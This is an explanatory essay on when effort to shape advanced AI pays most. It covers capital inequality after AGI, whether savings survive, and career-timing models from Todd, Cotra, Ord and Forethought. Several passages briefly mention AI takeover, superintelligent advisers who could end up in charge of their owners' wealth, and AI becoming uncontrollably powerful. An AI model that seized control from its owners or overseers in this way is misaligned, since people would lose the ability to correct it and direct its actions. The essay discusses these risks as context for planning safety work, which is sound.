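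They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. In America, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of public shares. If all income came from capital, and everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they expect income inequality to settle at perhaps 0.95. The highest recorded figure for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some people save more than others, the gap keeps widening until almost everything belongs to the heirs of the rich who saved most and invested for the long run.

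In principle, this lets a patient altruist increase her share. Suppose investments return 20% a year, she reinvests all of her returns, and everyone else spends half of theirs. After 50 years, her wealth relative to theirs will be about 77 times what it was at the start. The 100-fold gain she needed in the earlier calculation would take about 53 years.

But Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save the most and to earn better returns. Fast-growing AI companies often stay private, and ordinary pension savers cannot buy shares in them directly. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Many poorer households' main asset is a cheap house, which is of little use for building robots or data centres. A small saver's share of wealth is therefore more likely to shrink than to grow. If the theory is right, saving for afterwards makes sense mainly for people who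 already have a lot of money.

Wages might also survive in part if people keep paying for human relationships. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, raises this "relational sector" as one thing that could stay scarce.

Trammell and Patel think a global, highly progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become unusually generous. People could work for such a tax now, while governments still need workers. Alexander thought this was a poor cause for people worried about AI, because powerful politicians were already fighting for wealth taxes and losing, and a few more supporters would hardly help.

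### Whether savings would survive

All of this assumes that the people who own things before AGI will still own them afterwards. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, argues that they rely on unstated assumptions that are unlikely to hold. Their forecast requires, among other things, a world stable enough for owners to pass their wealth on to their descendants.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano notes in *Machine intelligence and capital* that the distribution of wealth 1,000 years ago seems to have had only a small or unpredictable effect on the world today. He thinks there is a good chance that AI will change this, so that whoever holds resources shortly after human-level AI arrives will keep an advantage for a very long time. Even if he is right, savings would first have to survive the transition, which could bring total war or state collapse, both of which have destroyed fortunes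 in the past.

Rudolf thinks fairly strong property rights will probably continue if things go well. Unless people enhance themselves enough to compete with superintelligent AI, he expects they would struggle to survive without these rights, because their main advantage will be that they start out owning a great deal. This explains why property rights would matter, but it gives AI systems or governments no particular reason to respect them.

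Owners could also keep legal title to their wealth but lose control of it. One commenter pointed out that rich people would rely on vastly superintelligent advisers to carry out their wishes, and that the advisers might then be in charge. *Keeping capital is the challenge* adds that capital will keep its value only if its owners can still get reliable information. An investor who cannot tell which reports are true has no good way to decide whom to trust with her money.

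A reader of *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* imagined turning $1,000 today into $1 million by 2040, when there might be much better things to buy, but admitted it was very unclear whether capital would still be worth anything. To estimate the value of saving, the saver has to multiply the $1 million by the chance that the money will still be honoured. A donation made this year avoids that risk, although the recipient may still waste it.

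## When does one person's influence peak, and how should that change a career?

Todd's career advice is less urgent than "now or never". In *Why AGI could be here soon*, his 2025 primer for 80,000 Hours, he told readers to maximise their impact over 4 to 15 years, a period that runs well past AGI. He also wanted them to prepare for the possibility that AGI doesn't happen and that valuable opportunities remain after 2040.

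He made a similar argument in a May 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. He said that what matters for a career is the time horizon for impact, the period over which a person can expect to have important opportunities to act. He expected the best years for people focused on AI to be those "immediately before and after" AGI. If AI develops slowly, there could still be a lot to do 10 or 15 years later. He recommended planning five or ten years ahead.

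The ten-year figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR. She remarked that a marriage starting today has an expected length of about ten years. *Til death or the Singularity* explains that she expects millions or billions of AI agents within seven or eight years, each far better than the best people in every field. Todd thought ten years a little long for planning a career. But even with a five-year horizon, someone who will be well placed in 2031 still has a chance to influence AI.

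### Ability and leverage

Todd explained his reasoning to 80,000 Hours the same month. A person's ability to help rises as she gains experience, while the leverage and neglectedness of AI fall as other people get involved. He said her impact peaks in the year "where those two cross".

If impact is ability *A*(*t*) multiplied by leverage *L*(*t*), it rises as long as ability grows by a larger percentage than leverage falls, and peaks when the two percentages are equal, or *A*′/*A* = −*L*′/*L*. The point where the ability and leverage curves cross doesn't identify this peak, because it depends on the units used to measure them.

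As an invented example, suppose leverage after *t* years is *e*<sup>−0.2*t*</sup>, so it falls by about 18% a year. Each person's ability is measured as a multiple of their own ability today. A beginner learns quickly and has ability 1 + 0.5*t*, while an established person has less left to learn and has ability 1 + 0.1*t*.

| Years from now | Leverage | Beginner's impact | Established person's impact |
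|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 1.37 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 1.29 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.36 |

The beginner's best year is year 3, while the established person should act immediately. Todd's rule would give a different year for the beginner, because her ability and leverage both start at 1, so they cross immediately. If leverage started at 10 instead, they would cross at about year 5, but her best year would still be year 3.

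The answer also depends on how fast leverage falls, which nobody has measured. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. If each person's leverage is inversely proportional to the community's size, it falls by 9–20% a year. The example uses a rate near the top of that range. With a rate near the bottom, where leverage is *e*<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>, the beginner's best year moves from year 3 to year 8.

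If the first system that can lock in a future brings the most pivotal moment, as Todd expects, leverage could rise until then and collapse afterwards, rather than fall steadily. A beginner's ability and leverage would both grow until that moment, so she would do best to be ready for it.

The model also leaves out what a person could achieve before their best year. It identifies only which year that is, so it doesn't justify doing nothing until then. If the beginner in the example could learn just as fast on the job, waiting three years to start work would reduce what she could achieve in ten years by about a third.

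### Whether a year of training pays

Sometimes people have to stop work to learn. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that if a year of training made someone 20% more productive, she would make up for the lost work after roughly four or five years. He concluded that the training was worth doing even with a five-year horizon.

This is slightly too generous. Suppose she produces nothing during the training year and then works at 1 + *g* times her old rate. Over a horizon of *H* years, including the training year, she produces (*H* − 1)(1 + *g*) instead of *H*. Training pays only if

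*H* > (1 + *g*)/*g*

If a year of training makes her 20% more productive, she needs five more years to make up for the lost year, or six in total. Over five years, including the training, she would do only 4.8 years' worth of work. Todd's primer uses a gain of 30%, which makes up for the lost year after about 4.3 years in total, so the training makes sense over nearly all of his 4-to-15-year period.

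The error is small. If she managed a quarter of her normal work while training, a 20% gain would make up for the lost work after 4.75 years. Falling leverage matters more, because the year she gives up is worth more than any later one. If leverage falls by 18% a year, as in the example, a 20% gain never makes up for the lost year. A 30% gain does so in about eight years.

Many people can gain far more than 30%, especially early on. For example, Todd thinks people can often retrain in machine learning or move into policy within a year. He advises people under 24 to concentrate on career capital, the skills, connections, credentials and reputation that raise what they can achieve later. He thinks people over 30 should mostly use the skills they have, and those in between could do either. He says this depends heavily on a person's opportunities. Often people don't have to choose between building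 skills and using them, because a job in the field may be the quickest way to learn.

### Short or medium timelines

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so people also have to decide which date to plan for. Some argue for planning as if it will come very soon, because in that case the world would be least prepared and the fewest people would be working on the problem, so each person's effort would matter most. If AGI came later, they could make new plans.

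Todd contrasted this with the case of a student who has just started college and might not graduate by 2029. He guessed that someone who had spent ten years rising to an influential government position could do 10 or 100 times more than a new graduate. The student might do better to bet on AGI taking longer, even though she could be too late. Averaging the two views, Todd advised people to plan for AGI arriving somewhat later than the earliest plausible date.

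His comparison leaves out the graduates who never reach a senior post. Suppose one in ten succeeds and the others can do no more than they could at the start. A tenfold advantage for the one who succeeds then averages out to 1.9-fold across all ten, and a hundredfold advantage to 10.9-fold. Leverage falls by a factor of 7.4 over ten years in the earlier example, so waiting would be worthwhile if senior officials can do 100 times as much as new graduates, but not if they can do only 10 times as much.

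Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives different advice to different people. It compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future is likely to go well afterwards, so two contributors estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. They multiplied their probabilities of avoiding failures such as extreme concentration of power, a pandemic or a hasty lock-in of bad values. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068.

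The two contributors disagree widely about how good the future will be, but both rate it higher in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, one by roughly 30% and the other by roughly 50%. Leaving aside how likely each date is, focusing on 2027 makes sense only if a person could reduce the risk of takeover by that much more in the 2027 case. For example, someone who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

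Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet this condition. It is less convinced about donors, because organisations would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well at short notice. People who want to improve a future without a takeover should tentatively focus on dates around 2045, since humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI takes longer to develop.

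The contributors admitted that many of their numbers were guesses, and that on another day they might have rated the 2027 future highest. Their estimates are too weak a basis for choosing which year to plan for, but they show why an experienced safety researcher and a foundation could reasonably choose different years.

### Which work to do first

The best time also depends on the kind of work. Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives one reason to delay work and several to do it early. The reason to delay is that distant threats are hard to assess. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that another risk mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

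Changing a field's direction and learning lasting skills are both worth more when done early. Recruiting also compounds, and Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to be done in sequence, which favours starting early, though he was least certain how much this mattered. He thought specialised research done in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

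When Ord wrote this in 2014, the median expert in a survey gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, 26 years away. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, 12 years away. The two milestones differ, but the expected date has hardly changed. By his reasoning, specialised research should now make up a larger part of the work than it did then, mainly because time has passed.

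Todd's career illustrates the choice. He told 80,000 Hours that he had published a short call to work on AI in about 2016 but had carried on building effective altruism himself. He thought this work suited his skills, and the movement's members could switch to whichever problem proved most pressing. Ord had recommended a similar approach. Todd now "almost" wishes he had followed his own call, because people who did so are often in senior positions at important nonprofits, safety teams and governments. He is describing only those who succeeded, but their careers suggest that working directly on a problem can also build career capital.

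### When AI can do the work

Todd expects digital workers to give people leverage, and he sees an early version of this in software, where each engineer now in effect manages about ten AI agents. Engineers say they are busier than before, because AI writes code faster than they can review it.

As with savings, being able to get more done does not bring more influence if everyone else's capacity grows faster. Todd estimates that once AI can do AI research, each company could run the equivalent of 10 million researchers, about 1,000 times the present workforce. This implies that there are about 10,000 researchers now, so each is a ten-thousandth of the total. If one of them later directed 100 AI researchers while a single company ran 10 million, she could get 100 times as much done, but her workforce would be a hundred-thousandth the size of that company's, so her share would be a tenth of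 what it was.

Which figure matters depends on her aim. To find a flaw in a safety method, she needs to do enough research, and it hardly matters how much other people do. To win a political argument or steer a company, she has to compete with everyone else who has AI workers.

Early AGI might also do the most useful safety work itself. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more in their safety work as it improves. Wiblin, who interviewed her in October 2025, says she is fairly optimistic about this approach. She wants companies to shift large amounts of AI labour from making AI smarter to alignment (making AI do what people intend), defence against pandemics and cyberattacks, and better collective decisions. But she thinks the period between automated AI research and uncontrollably powerful AI could last a year or less.

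If the plan works, the peak of influence comes later, during that short period, and it might belong only to the few people who decide what the AI workers do. None of the companies had committed a definite share of AI labour to safety, so a few safety-minded employees could matter a great deal if they were still there. Todd observed that people who disagree with their company's mission tend to leave within a couple of years, so someone who joins in 2026 hoping to be useful in 2031 may be gone by then.

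Cotra advises using the time before this period mainly for work that inherently takes a long time. She also wants much better early warning. Every three months, companies could report their highest internal test scores and the share of code changes that AI mostly writes and mostly reviews. Somebody has to get companies to commit to this before the rapid progress starts.

Research that nobody finishes in time could still help. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an incomplete research agenda to capable AI. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

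Leaving the problem to AI is risky in any case. Geoffrey Irving, whose new nonprofit Resolution pursues neglected safety research, told Reed in June 2026 that the companies' plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. That is a reason to do some of the research now, even if AI might later do it faster.

### Whether the window is closing

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Todd for 80,000 Hours, warned in her summary that the chance to influence the future "could be closing fast" if forecasts of early automation are right. She added that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline.

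The European Union's AI Act, one of the first sets of AI rules, has been in force since 2024, so it is too late to shape the original law, but people can still influence how regulators apply it and whether legislators amend it. Forethought expects that if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, there will be no binding international agreement on transformative AI. It also expects the safety community to lose influence if AI takes longer, because many of its members now work at or with the leading companies. Governments or Chinese developers might be much harder for them to reach.

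Todd says people have given very little thought to other important choices, such as which instructions powerful AI should obey, or whether a company's chief executive should be able to direct it alone. He would also like a pause of a year or two if AI starts to accelerate its own development. He doubts that companies would pause voluntarily, so he wants people to build political support beforehand.

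The field is less neglected than it was. In May 2026 Todd estimated that 1,000 or 2,000 people worked full time on the risk of losing control of AI, while perhaps 100,000 to a million worked on making AI more capable. His 2025 figure of a few thousand covered AI risks more broadly, so the two can't be used to measure the field's growth. Todd considers much of the work on concentration of power even more neglected than alignment.

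Money seems to be less scarce than people. The host of The Cognitive Revolution concluded from the interview that ambitious projects could find plenty of funding. Todd told 80,000 Hours that METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. More money would still help METR, which must compete with AI companies' salaries and pay for computing power. But if METR's staff shortage is typical, a capable engineer who could start this year has more reason to hurry than a donor does.
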